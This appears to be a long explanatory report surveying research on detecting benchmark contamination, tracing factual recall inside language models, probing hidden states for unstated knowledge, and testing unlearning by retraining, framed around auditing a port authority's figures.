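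More training on fresh text weakened the effect of a given number of copies. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up roughly 2% of the largest model's training data. A leaked benchmark is likely to make up a far smaller share of a commercial model's training data. But the larger models benefited more from the same number of copies, so the threshold of 100 does not carry over to them. None of these models could solve the problems by reasoning, so the experiment cannot measure how much contamination adds to the score of a model that can.

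### Contamination in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long solutions before answering. Developers usually train them in two stages after pretraining. The model first learns from worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. It then attempts problems, and reinforcement learning makes attempts that earn a reward more likely, for example those that reach a correct final answer.

*On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) added half of the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, with worked solutions, to the first stage. It then tested whether the model's responses could be used to tell these questions from the other half. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks for Qwen2.5 7B. The last two columns show how well two membership tests, the loss and a version of LiRA, separated the halves.

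| Worked solutions in training | Reinforcement learning | Score | AUC, loss | AUC, LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other problems only | None | 38.4% | – | – |
| Other problems only | On other problems | 40.5% | – | – |
| Benchmark questions included | None | 47.2% | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Benchmark questions included | On other problems | 45.6% | 0.61 | 0.80 |

Contamination raised the score by about 9 points before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues put the remaining advantage afterwards at about 7 points, but they compared the model with an uncontaminated one that had not gone through reinforcement learning. The advantage is about 5 points when both models have gone through it. The score therefore stayed inflated while the evidence of exposure weakened. After 156 steps of reinforcement learning in total, using the loss to detect exposure worked little better than chance.

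Four more rounds of ordinary fine-tuning on other problems did not hide the contamination, so the model had not simply forgotten the questions. Wang and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how much one update can change the model. In their analysis, clipping raises the probability of correct solutions more for unseen questions than for seen ones, which narrows the gap that the tests rely on. When they removed clipping, the AUC of the loss stayed at 0.73.

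Contamination was even harder to detect when it was the last stage of training. Wang and colleagues took four finished reasoning models and trained them only on benchmark questions with worked solutions. The average scores rose by 3 to 12 points, but LiRA's AUC was only 0.52 to 0.66, and most other tests were close to chance. A tester normally has the questions and final answers but not the worked solutions used in training, so the tests had to score the models' own responses. The models' confidence had also risen about equally on seen and unseen questions.

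This last result also makes the higher scores harder to interpret, because if training on half the questions helps with the other half, some of the gain may be real improvement on that kind of problem. Wang and colleagues call the whole gain inflation, but they measured it against the same models before the extra training. Comparing the scores with scores on newly written questions would show how much of the gain carries over, even where the membership tests fail.

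### Detectors for reinforcement learning

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, proposed a test for models that encountered the benchmark during reinforcement learning itself. This stage rewards successful solutions instead of teaching the model to reproduce a given text, so the usual probability scores may reveal little. But repeated rewards can narrow the model's approach to a familiar problem. The test, called Self-Critique, works as follows:

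1. Ask the model to solve the problem, and record its entropy at each token of the solution.
2. Show the model its solution, ask for a different one, and record the entropy again.
3. Compute how similar the two entropy sequences are, and reduce the result if the solutions differ in length.

High similarity suggests that the model could not depart from its first approach and had probably trained on the problem. If the similarity is 0.9 and the solutions have 800 and 1,000 tokens, the score is 0.9 × 800/1,000, or 0.72.

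Tao and colleagues tried the test on two competition mathematics benchmarks and two sets of logic puzzles. Its average AUC was 0.70 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.64 for a DeepSeek mathematics model, compared with 0.59 and 0.54 for the best earlier method. The test needs token probabilities, but those of the three most likely tokens at each step are nearly enough. The test is still too weak to determine whether a model trained on a particular question.

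Self-Critique only partly addresses Wang and colleagues' findings. They found that adding benchmark questions to a short period of reinforcement learning made no significant difference to the score. The large gains came from worked solutions in the earlier stage, which Self-Critique does not target. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) also addresses the reinforcement learning stage, but looks for traces of contamination in the model's activations. It reports better detection than methods that use only the model's output, but it requires white-box access.

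## Tracing inside a model whether an answer was recalled or guessed

A model that recalls the port's container total and a model that guesses it can produce the same text. An auditor with white-box access can also examine the computation that produced the text and check whether it resembles the process models seem to use to retrieve facts. If this worked reliably, the auditor could judge each answer separately, whereas a guessing baseline is only an average over many questions.

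### The standard account of recall

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a hidden state, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds two terms to it:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier positions, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) uses only the state at its own position. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

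*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), by Geva, Bastings and colleagues, describes recall in three steps. Given the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the early layers add many of Obama's attributes to the hidden state at the end of his name. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the final position, and the upper layers extract the attribute that completes the prompt, "Honolulu".

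Researchers test this account with two interventions. The first is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It runs the model three times on the same prompt: once normally, once with random noise added to the subject's name, and once with the noise but with one internal part, such as the output of a single MLP, restored to its value from the normal run. The importance of that part is

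indirect effect = P(answer, with noise and one part restored) − P(answer, with noise)

Suppose "Honolulu" has a probability of 0.60 in the normal run, 0.05 with noise, and 0.38 once the researcher restores one MLP output. Restoring that output raised the probability by 0.33, which is the indirect effect, and recovered 60% of the 0.55 lost to the noise. In GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers at the last token of the subject recovered the most. Meng and colleagues took this to be where the model looks up the fact.

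The second intervention blocks attention from the final position to the subject's name over several consecutive layers and measures how much the answer's probability drops. A large drop means that the answer depended on information from the name. A small drop is harder to interpret because the information may have moved to other positions in earlier layers, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge.

Recall happens in different places in different models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho et al., 2025) traced facts that 17 models had completed correctly. GPT and Llama models relied mainly on early MLPs, as expected, but Qwen models, and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, relied more on early attention layers. The evidence for Qwen was mixed. Replacing the output of those attention layers with its noisy version hardly changed the indirect effect, and only a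 stronger intervention, setting the output of five layers at a time to zero, confirmed the result. An auditor would therefore have to establish what recall looks like in each model family before looking for it in an answer.

### Recall, heuristics and guesswork

Most of these experiments used only correct answers and assumed that the model had recalled each one. Saynova and colleagues examined that assumption with a method called PRISM, which sorts a model's predictions by three criteria:

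1. Is the model completing a fact? After "was born in", a place name qualifies and "the" does not.
2. Is the prediction confident? It must be among the model's three most likely next tokens for at least five wordings of the prompt.
3. Could a shallow heuristic have produced it? Filters check whether the answer repeats part of the subject's name, whether the name suggests a place or nationality, and whether the model gives the same answer when "he", "she" or "it" replaces the name.

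Predictions that fail the first test are classed as generic text. A prediction is classed as guesswork if its subject is obscure and the model makes it for only one wording of the prompt. To collect heuristic predictions, the researchers used invented names, since the model cannot have memorized facts about them. GPT-2 XL, for instance, predicted that "Hirashima Hideyoshi" was a citizen of Japan. A prediction is classed as exact recall only if it is confident and correct, no filter flags it, and its subject's Wikipedia page is popular enough that the model has probably learned the fact.

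Saynova and colleagues then applied the filters to the 1,209 facts behind the original causal-tracing result, which come from a standard dataset called CounterFact. They flagged 510 of these as likely to rest on heuristics: 335 because of the prompt, 155 because of a person's name and 20 because of both. Elsewhere in the paper they write only that the 510 "may" rest on heuristics, which is safer because a filter shows only that a heuristic was available. A model that could have guessed a Japanese novelist's nationality from his name may also have known it. The filters flagged 41% of the facts about popular subjects and 47% of those about obscure ones, so a flag is weak evidence of whether the model knew the fact. Only 478 of the 1,209 facts were both unflagged and about popular subjects.

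The four kinds of prediction produced different patterns inside GPT-2 XL. The last two columns of the table show how much the prediction's probability fell when the researchers blocked attention to the subject or to the other words.

| Prediction | Most important parts in causal tracing | Subject blocked | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Middle-layer MLPs at the end of the subject | 80% | 15–45% |
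| Heuristics | No single place | Almost no drop | About 20% |
| Guesswork | Late layers at the final position | 40% | 50% |
| Generic text | Late layers at the final position | 7% | 50% |

Exact recall fits the standard account best. But Saynova and colleagues also tested a mix of the three kinds of factual prediction in roughly equal numbers. The average still peaked at the middle-layer MLPs, although two thirds of the items showed no such peak when tested separately. An average over many answers can therefore look like recall even if the model guessed most of them.

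An auditor needs to judge individual answers. Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to classify each prediction by type, using causal-tracing results. For GPT-2 XL, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It correctly classified 180 of 250 cases of exact recall and misclassified 43 of 500 guesses and heuristic predictions as recall. On these figures, a "recall" label multiplies by about eight the odds that the model recalled the answer rather than guessing or using a heuristic.

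That is probably too optimistic for an audit. The examples of exact recall concern popular subjects and the others concern obscure or invented ones, so the network may partly have learned to detect how well known a subject is. GPT-2 XL's examples of exact recall also cover only 191 facts, each in several wordings, and the test may have included facts from the network's training data. The tracing patterns also changed when the researchers looked at low-probability predictions, which are common for obscure figures like those in a port's report.

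PRISM doesn't cover answers that a model works out, such as the sum of four quarterly container totals. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, looked for separate recall and reasoning components in Qwen2.5 7B. Disabling the recall components cut accuracy by 15% on recall questions and 2% on reasoning questions. Disabling the reasoning components cut it by 3% on recall questions and 14% on reasoning questions. The evidence is thin because each set had only 30 questions, so 15% amounts to four or five answers. Some of the reasoning questions were puzzles about unfamiliar languages, which differ from recall questions like "What is the capital of France?" in much more than the need to reason. The abstract extends the finding to Llama and Mistral models, but the conclusion lists tests on them as future work.

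### Errors that look like recall

If the internal pattern of recall meant that a model knew the answer, wrong answers should lack it. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that many wrong answers have it too. They put 12,293 questions to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or birth date. They then blocked attention to the person's name and measured how far the model's predictions shifted, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With H for entropy, P for the original probabilities and Q for those after blocking, it is

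JS = H(average of P and Q) − ½ × [H(P) + H(Q)]

It is 0 if blocking changes nothing, and about 0.15 if blocking lowers the probability of one of two possible answers from 0.9 to 0.5.

The researchers called an error "associated" if its divergence exceeded the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. A model whose training text often mentions Barack Obama near "Chicago" may wrongly give Chicago as his birthplace, which is an associated error. If it names Portland as the birthplace of somebody it has no information about, the error is unassociated. Llama 3 gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

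Correct answers and associated errors looked much alike throughout the model. They had to respond similarly to blocked attention, because that was how the researchers defined associated errors. But they also responded similarly when the researchers corrupted the hidden states at the name or at the final position, a test that played no part in the definition. In the final position's hidden states, unassociated errors formed a separate cluster, while associated errors overlapped with correct answers.

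Cheang and colleagues then tested five ways of detecting errors. Three train a classifier on internal signals, and two use a single number. The table gives the AUC for separating correct answers from each kind of error.

| Signal | Llama 3: associated | Llama 3: unassociated | Mistral: associated | Mistral: unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
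| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the final position | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

For Llama 3, the AUC was 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. Page views (last row) use no information from the model, yet they separated correct answers from unassociated errors almost as well as the internal signals did. Llama 3 correctly answered 52% of the questions about the most popular people and 5% of those about the least popular. Much of the detectors' success may therefore come from recognizing well-known people.

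Associated errors would be a serious problem in an audit of the port's report. A model asked for this year's container total might give last year's, 403,337, because it has learned to associate that number with the port. Internally, this could look just like recall of the right figure, so an auditor would still have to check the answer against the report.

Lucky guesses create the opposite problem. Cheang and colleagues labeled every correct answer as knowledge, without checking whether the model had guessed it. They reduced this risk by choosing facts that are hard to guess. For example, they excluded nationality because names often give it away. But their threshold is the average divergence of the correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it unless all have the same value. The same test would have classed those answers as unassociated if they had been wrong. Some may be lucky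 guesses, and others may be facts that the model retrieved in a way the test doesn't detect. Sorting the correct answers by divergence too would have been a useful check for an audit, which is mainly concerned with how the model produced its correct answers.

### Features for known and unknown names

Another approach looks for an internal signal that the model recognizes the subject of the question. Hidden states mix many kinds of information, so researchers separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to approximate each state as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands:

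hidden state ≈ constant + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a feature's fixed direction, and each *a* measures how active that feature is. Most of the *a* values are zero for any given token. Researchers can test what a feature does by adding a multiple of its direction to the hidden state or by removing that direction.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Each feature's score was

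separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

A feature that is active on 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. Reversing the subtraction finds features for unknown entities. The researchers chose the features whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest, to avoid any that responded only to athletes. One chosen feature was active on "LeBron James", and another on the invented player "Wilson Brown". On 283 songs released after the models' training, the features for unknown entities were more active and those for known entities less active, as expected.

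Changing these features changed the answers. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing this feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but could lead the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The unknown-entity feature also reduced attention to the entity's name, a step in the standard account of recall, while the known-entity feature increased it. The effects on refusals were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B.

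In March 2025, researchers described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. Features that promote an "I can't answer" reply seem to be active by default in any conversation with a user, and features for familiar names and topics suppress them. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replies with an apology when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

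This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but has not learned the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Similarly, a model trained on many documents about Rotterdam might confidently invent a figure for the silt removed from one of the port's basins. Active known-entity features are therefore much stronger evidence that a model recognizes the port than that it has learned a particular figure.

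The researchers also caution that they found only part of the mechanism. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect. Ferrando and colleagues likewise used changes about twice as large as the hidden state. These experiments show what a feature can do when it is changed this strongly, which may differ from what it does in an ordinary answer.

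Refusal features may also reflect tone more than knowledge. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks down the direction in a small model's hidden states that separates refusals from wrong answers. This direction consists of features for hedging, politeness, apology and official-sounding language, and only one of them, which produces the opening word of a refusal, accounts for the causal effect. The study found no feature that marks an invented answer, so an auditor who sees no sign of refusal in a model's activations can't conclude that the model is recalling a fact.

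### Features that predict errors and features that cause them

*HalluSAE* (2026) links individual features to specific kinds of error, including two that are active when a model substitutes a wrong number. Such a feature would be useful in a figure probe if it marked when the model lacked the number. But a feature can predict errors without causing them. For example, if questions with long numbers are hard, a feature that responds to long numbers will be more active on wrong answers, even if it doesn't affect the model's answer.

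In October 2026, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tested this distinction on two Gemma 3 models and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured each model's preference by the margin

m = score of the correct option − score of the best wrong option

where the scores are the raw numbers, called logits, that the model converts into probabilities. A positive margin means that the model picks the correct option.

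Classifiers trained on the features distinguished wrong answers from correct ones moderately well, with an average AUC of 0.72. The researchers then measured how much each feature depended on the letter of the correct option, the prompt format, the order of the options, or the topic and length of the text. They dropped any feature that ranked in the top fifth on one of these measures. This filter and several others reduced about 81,000 candidates to 2,205, and further ranking left 55 for intervention.

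They changed these features one at a time, by setting them to zero or to their average or by raising them, and compared the results with changes to randomly chosen features. When they changed features across the text of the question and the options, the selected features moved the margin by 0.187 on average and the random ones by 0.146. The selected features corrected 0.189% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random features, but they also turned 36 correct answers into wrong ones while correcting 35. The selected features therefore had some causal influence, but very little. At the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, they moved the margin less than random features did.

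The same study adapted the method from *HalluSAE* to these models. Its features predicted errors with an AUC of 0.775, but randomly chosen sets of features reached 0.761. Of the 711 features the method used, 95.5% failed the check for format and content in every setting. Changing them moved the margin much more than changing the other features did, but did not detectably increase the share of errors corrected. Nourbakhsh and colleagues did not repeat the original method's search for the best layers, so their result may understate how well the method works. They also changed only one feature at a time in two small models, so this test could miss a cause spread over many features.

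A feature that only predicts errors could still help an auditor pick out answers to check more closely, provided it also works on new questions in a different format. But without evidence from interventions, its activity doesn't explain why the model gave an answer.

### From a stored association to a document

Causal tracing as Saynova and colleagues used it examines one token at a time, but the port's figure of "286,140" takes several. A model that knows only the rounded figure could recall the first token and guess the last, so the auditor would have to trace each token separately. Recall tests of this kind also require white-box access, so usually only the developer can apply them to a commercial chatbot.

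Access to the weights would still not reveal where the model learned a fact. Suppose one model learned the container total from the port's annual report and another from the newspaper. In both, the hidden state at the port's name could supply "418,260", blocking attention to the name could make that answer far less likely, and the known-entity features could be active. These tests can support the claim that an answer depended on an association stored in the weights, but they can't identify the document that supplied it.

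## Finding knowledge that a model does not state

A chatbot that gives the wrong figure for the silt removed from the east basin may still have learned the right one. Calderon and colleagues found that even leading models commonly fail to state facts they have learned. An audit that counts only correct answers misses this knowledge.

The easiest remedy is to let the model reason before it answers. In the same study, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not directly recall, and it helped most with obscure facts and reversed questions. But reasoning also helps a model work out figures it never learned, so the auditor should allow it on the control documents too. More demanding methods include searching the model's activations for the right answer, giving the model part of the answer, and training the model further to see whether it then states the answer.

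### Training a linear probe

A linear probe turns a hidden state into a probability that an answer is correct:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here *h* is the hidden state at one layer after the model has processed a question and a candidate answer. The probe multiplies each number in *h* by a weight from the list *w*, adds the products and adds a constant *b*. If the total is 1.2, the probability is 77%; if it is −0.8, the probability is 31%. Training works as follows:

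1. Collect questions with known answers, and pair each question with a right and a wrong answer.
2. Run every pair through the model and record the hidden states at each layer.
3. For each layer, find the *w* and *b* that best separate right answers from wrong ones.
4. Choose the best layer using a second set of questions.
5. Test the probe on a third set.

The model's weights stay the same throughout. The facts in the test must not appear in the first two sets. Otherwise, the probe could learn from its own training that 286,140 is right, and its correct answer would look like evidence of the model's knowledge.

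A second control is to train another probe on the same examples with the labels "right" and "wrong" shuffled. *Selectivity* is the real probe's AUC minus the shuffled probe's, so AUCs of 0.80 and 0.52 give a selectivity of 0.28. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter version for probes on a model's written reasoning. It shuffles labels only among states at the same position in the reasoning, so that recognizing the position does not count toward a probe's score. An auditor could similarly shuffle labels only among questions of the same type.

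However, a control with shuffled labels cannot show whether a probe detects truth or only plausibility. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to both, so a probe that has learned only to recognize plausible answers will still beat this control easily.

To test whether plausibility explains the result, the auditor can train and test the same kind of probe on a model that never saw the corpus. If that probe ranks the port's true figures just as high, the first result is not evidence that the audited model learned them from the report. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of models trained to believe false facts, probes on multiple-choice questions rated the false facts as true both in the trained models and in the original model, which had not had this training. The researchers suspected that the probes worked poorly in that format.

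If no unexposed model is available, the auditor can train a classifier on the text alone. *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings* (Sharma, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does this with embedding models, which convert a sentence into a list of numbers. Its classifiers predicted which true statements a language model would accept as true. On one collection of facts, the best classifier was right about GPT-4o 89% of the time, compared with 69% for always predicting the more common response. On another, the figures were 60% and 51%. For Llama 3.1 8B on the first collection, the best embedding model had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.61 for a classifier that used Llama's own hidden states. A probe can evidently do well without detecting anything specific to the model. But embedding models have also learned facts, so a probe that fails to beat one may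 still be detecting real knowledge.

### Right answers that were never produced

*Inside-Out* reports the most thorough search for unstated knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues computed their ranking score K twice, once from output probabilities and once from a linear probe. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model and had another language model grade them. In 64% of cases, the samples did not include the reference answer from Wikidata, a public database, so they added it by hand.

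One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, which misled Gemma. The table shows three ways of scoring Gemma's candidate answers.

| Answer | Probability of producing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
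| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |

The third column comes from showing the model each answer and asking whether it is correct. This was always the best of the output-based scores, so the researchers compared the probe with it:

relative gap = (K from the probe − K from the best output score) / K from the best output score

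In the Volvo example the gap is 0.375 / 0.625, or 60%. Over all questions it averaged 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The probe did better for every model and every type of question. Its scores are useful only for ranking, though, since it gave even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right.

For 9% of questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. The share was 7.2% under a stricter definition, which also required that the model had not produced the right answer in any other wording and gave it a probability below 1%.

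Models would answer more questions correctly if they could use this knowledge. Their ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised this to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the sampled answers would have raised it to 32.0%.

### Do the controls rule out plausibility?

The design of *Inside-Out* makes a simple error unlikely. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 other questions and removed overlaps, such as a training question about one spouse and a test question about the other. The model itself generated the wrong answers, so they were at least plausible to it. The researchers also trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer, because otherwise the probe might have learned to recognize familiar questions instead of right answers.

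But the study did not test shuffled labels, an unexposed model or a text-only classifier. The answers are hard to guess, which limits how much plausible guessing can help, but a title can still hint at its author's nationality. The comparison also favors the probe, which was trained on 2,000 examples, while the output scores used no training.

The 9% result has another weakness. In those questions, the right answer came from Wikidata and all its competitors came from the model's samples. Some samples contained extra words or explanations, so a probe that favored short, clean names would have had an advantage. A simple check is to add a wrong name from Wikidata, such as another person's spouse, and count how often the probe ranks it first. Until someone runs such controls, the experiment is good evidence that hidden states rank answers better than output probabilities do, but weaker evidence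 that the models had learned those particular facts.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that plausibility can account for much of a probe's success. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. The AUC was still 0.82 when they removed the premises, which made it impossible to tell whether the conclusions followed.

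The effect depended on how the false conclusions were made. When they were negations of true ones, the conclusion alone gave an AUC of 0.93. When they were made by swapping the roles of two things in the sentence, the conclusion alone gave only 0.59, compared with 0.92 with the premises. This is another reason to use decoys that differ only in their digits.

Most of the hidden information was also available from the output. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUC of 0.89, but it was always positive, so the model always answered yes. Raising the threshold for a "yes" increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUC was only 0.01 higher than that of the output scores. An auditor with gray-box access may therefore learn almost as much without the activations.

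This doesn't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends on how answers to the same question are ranked, not on where the dividing line is. Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote their own conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as length and format, predicted one model's correctness with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for its hidden states. This finding is more relevant to the gap, although factual answers of a few words offer fewer such cues. A text-only classifier would show whether those cues matter.

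*Not One Belief* (2026) notes that signals of truthfulness transfer poorly from one dataset to another, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood. An auditor who trains a probe on questions about spouses and authors should therefore check that it works on numbers before using it on the port's figures.

### Answers lost between the middle layers and the output

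A model can give a wrong answer even when the right one can be decoded from its middle layers. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for such cases in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 factual questions for each model. When a model did not rank the first token of the right answer highest, they checked whether they could decode that token from the middle layers, which they defined as those between 40% and 90% of the way through the model.

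One method, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to an earlier hidden state, skipping the remaining layers. A second does the same after correcting the hidden state for its depth, and the third is a trained probe. An answer counted as readable if its first token scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question. For a birthplace, the other answers would be other people's birthplaces, so recognizing that the answer should be a place is not enough.

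The logit lens recovered the right answer in 23–42% of failures, depending on the model, and the corrected version in 33–43%. The trained probe recovered it in 27–31%, compared with 10–15% for a probe trained on randomized labels. Picking at random among the right answer and eight decoys would succeed 11% of the time. But all three methods agreed on only 10–16% of failures, so decoding by one method is not enough for an auditor to call an individual fact known.

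Ruscio and Thompson also tested what the final step was missing by changing the last hidden state until its support for the right token was typical of the model's successes. This put the right token first in 83–92% of failures, while random changes of the same size did so in at most 0.6%. The experiment shows how the right answer fails to rank first at the output, but it doesn't show that the model knew the answer, because the researchers used the right answer to make the change. Failures with readable answers were no easier to correct than the others.

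Even with this help, the models completed the full answer correctly in only 31–38% of failures. As with causal tracing, the auditor would have to test every token of the port's figure.

Prompt format also affected the result. A model answered some questions correctly in one format and incorrectly in another. Trying several formats is therefore a simple way to reduce false negatives, as long as the controls get the same number of attempts.

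### Supplying the first token

In an unrelated paper also called *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started the model's reply with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue, which requires no access to hidden states. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the wrong answers on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens.

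The token also gives away part of the answer. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris. To measure recognition separately, Sok and colleagues tested each question once with the first token of its own answer and once with the first token of another question's answer of the same type. They chose pairs of tokens to which the model had given similar probabilities. The model changed its answer about as often after the wrong token as after the right one, so a change alone doesn't show that it recognized the right token. But it continued the right token more confidently in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

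This is evidence of some stored knowledge across many questions, but it is too weak to settle any one of them. The method works better with long figures. If the auditor supplies "286,", those digits reveal the approximate amount of silt, but a model that is guessing would still continue with "140" only about once in a thousand attempts.

### A small model of classical Chinese

A model's expressions of doubt are a poor guide to what it has learned. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a model with 318 million parameters from scratch on classical Chinese. They then measured its perplexity on groups of 92 short descriptions of historical events. Average perplexity was 31.3 for real events and 74.7 for fabricated ones, or 2.39 times as high. It was highest, at 132.8, for real events with a fictional action attached.

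The wording of the model's answers did not reflect this difference. Phrases of doubt appeared in 8.3% of its answers to familiar questions but only 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. The researchers attribute this to a convention in the source texts, where officials say "this foolish minister does not know" before answering confidently. The figures come from seven stages of a single training run, so it is uncertain whether doubt is really more common on familiar questions. In seven other small models, trained on English or Japanese, doubt was also not significantly more common on unfamiliar questions.

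The higher perplexity on fabricated events is weaker evidence of historical knowledge than it appears. The researchers wrote the prompts, and some of the false ones are absurd. In one, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination and presents "the art of flight". A model could assign this a low probability without knowing anything about Su Shi. Familiar phrases may also have lowered perplexity on the true prompts, since "Huo Qubing marched from Longxi", part of a real event, occurs 40 times in the training data. Two of the three Japanese models had lower average perplexity on the fabricated events. All eight models had at most 1.6 billion parameters and no training as assistants, so their failure to express doubt may not carry over to chatbots trained to admit ignorance.

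Perplexity comes from output probabilities, so the study does not show that hidden states contain any information beyond those probabilities. An auditor could run the same comparison with gray-box access, but the perturbed-figure probe is a better version because its decoys are as plausible as the true figures.

### The retraining test

Probes only detect what appears in a model's activations, so they can miss a fact stored in its weights if the question doesn't bring it out. Research on *unlearning*, which tries to make models forget dangerous or private information, has produced a test for such facts. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, asked whether a model that no longer gives an answer has lost the information or only stopped expressing it. They give an example in which linear probes find little in an unlearned model, although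 users can still extract the information with cleverly worded prompts.

By their definition, a fact is gone if the weights would have been no different had the fact been different:

I(weights after unlearning; answer) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so they estimate it:

1. Collect facts that the model should have forgotten and that reveal nothing about one another.
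2. Split them at random into a training set and a test set.
3. Train the model on the first set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the second.

If researchers retrain a model on some of the facts and its accuracy also rises on the others, the information was probably still in the weights. The retraining can reverse a general tendency to withhold the facts, which also makes the others accessible.

Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. They computed

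recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For information from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods. This rate is not corrected for guessing. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a model that had lost all of this information would score 25% by guessing and still have a recovery rate of 36%, well below 88%.

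### Why the facts must be independent

The reasoning fails if the retaught facts help the model work out the others. For example, if the auditor teaches the model the port's four quarterly totals, the model can add them to get the annual total, so a correct answer is not evidence that it already knew that total.

Deeb and Roger checked for such leaks using invented people with random birth years, so that knowing one person's birth year would not help predict another's. After retraining, a model that had never learned the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. The difference may be due to luck, because 31.2% was the best of several runs.

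Real documents are harder to separate. In *FictionalQA*, training a model on some invented events also raised its accuracy on events that were not in its training data. An auditor who ran the retraining test without a control could have mistaken that rise for evidence of stored knowledge.

The port authority should therefore retrain an unexposed model in the same way. Suppose it has 200 independent facts in five groups of 40. It trains each model on four groups, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been the test group. If the audited model averages 52% and the unexposed model 40%, the difference is 12 points, with a 95% margin of roughly 10 points either way. With only one test group of 40, the margin would be about 22 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

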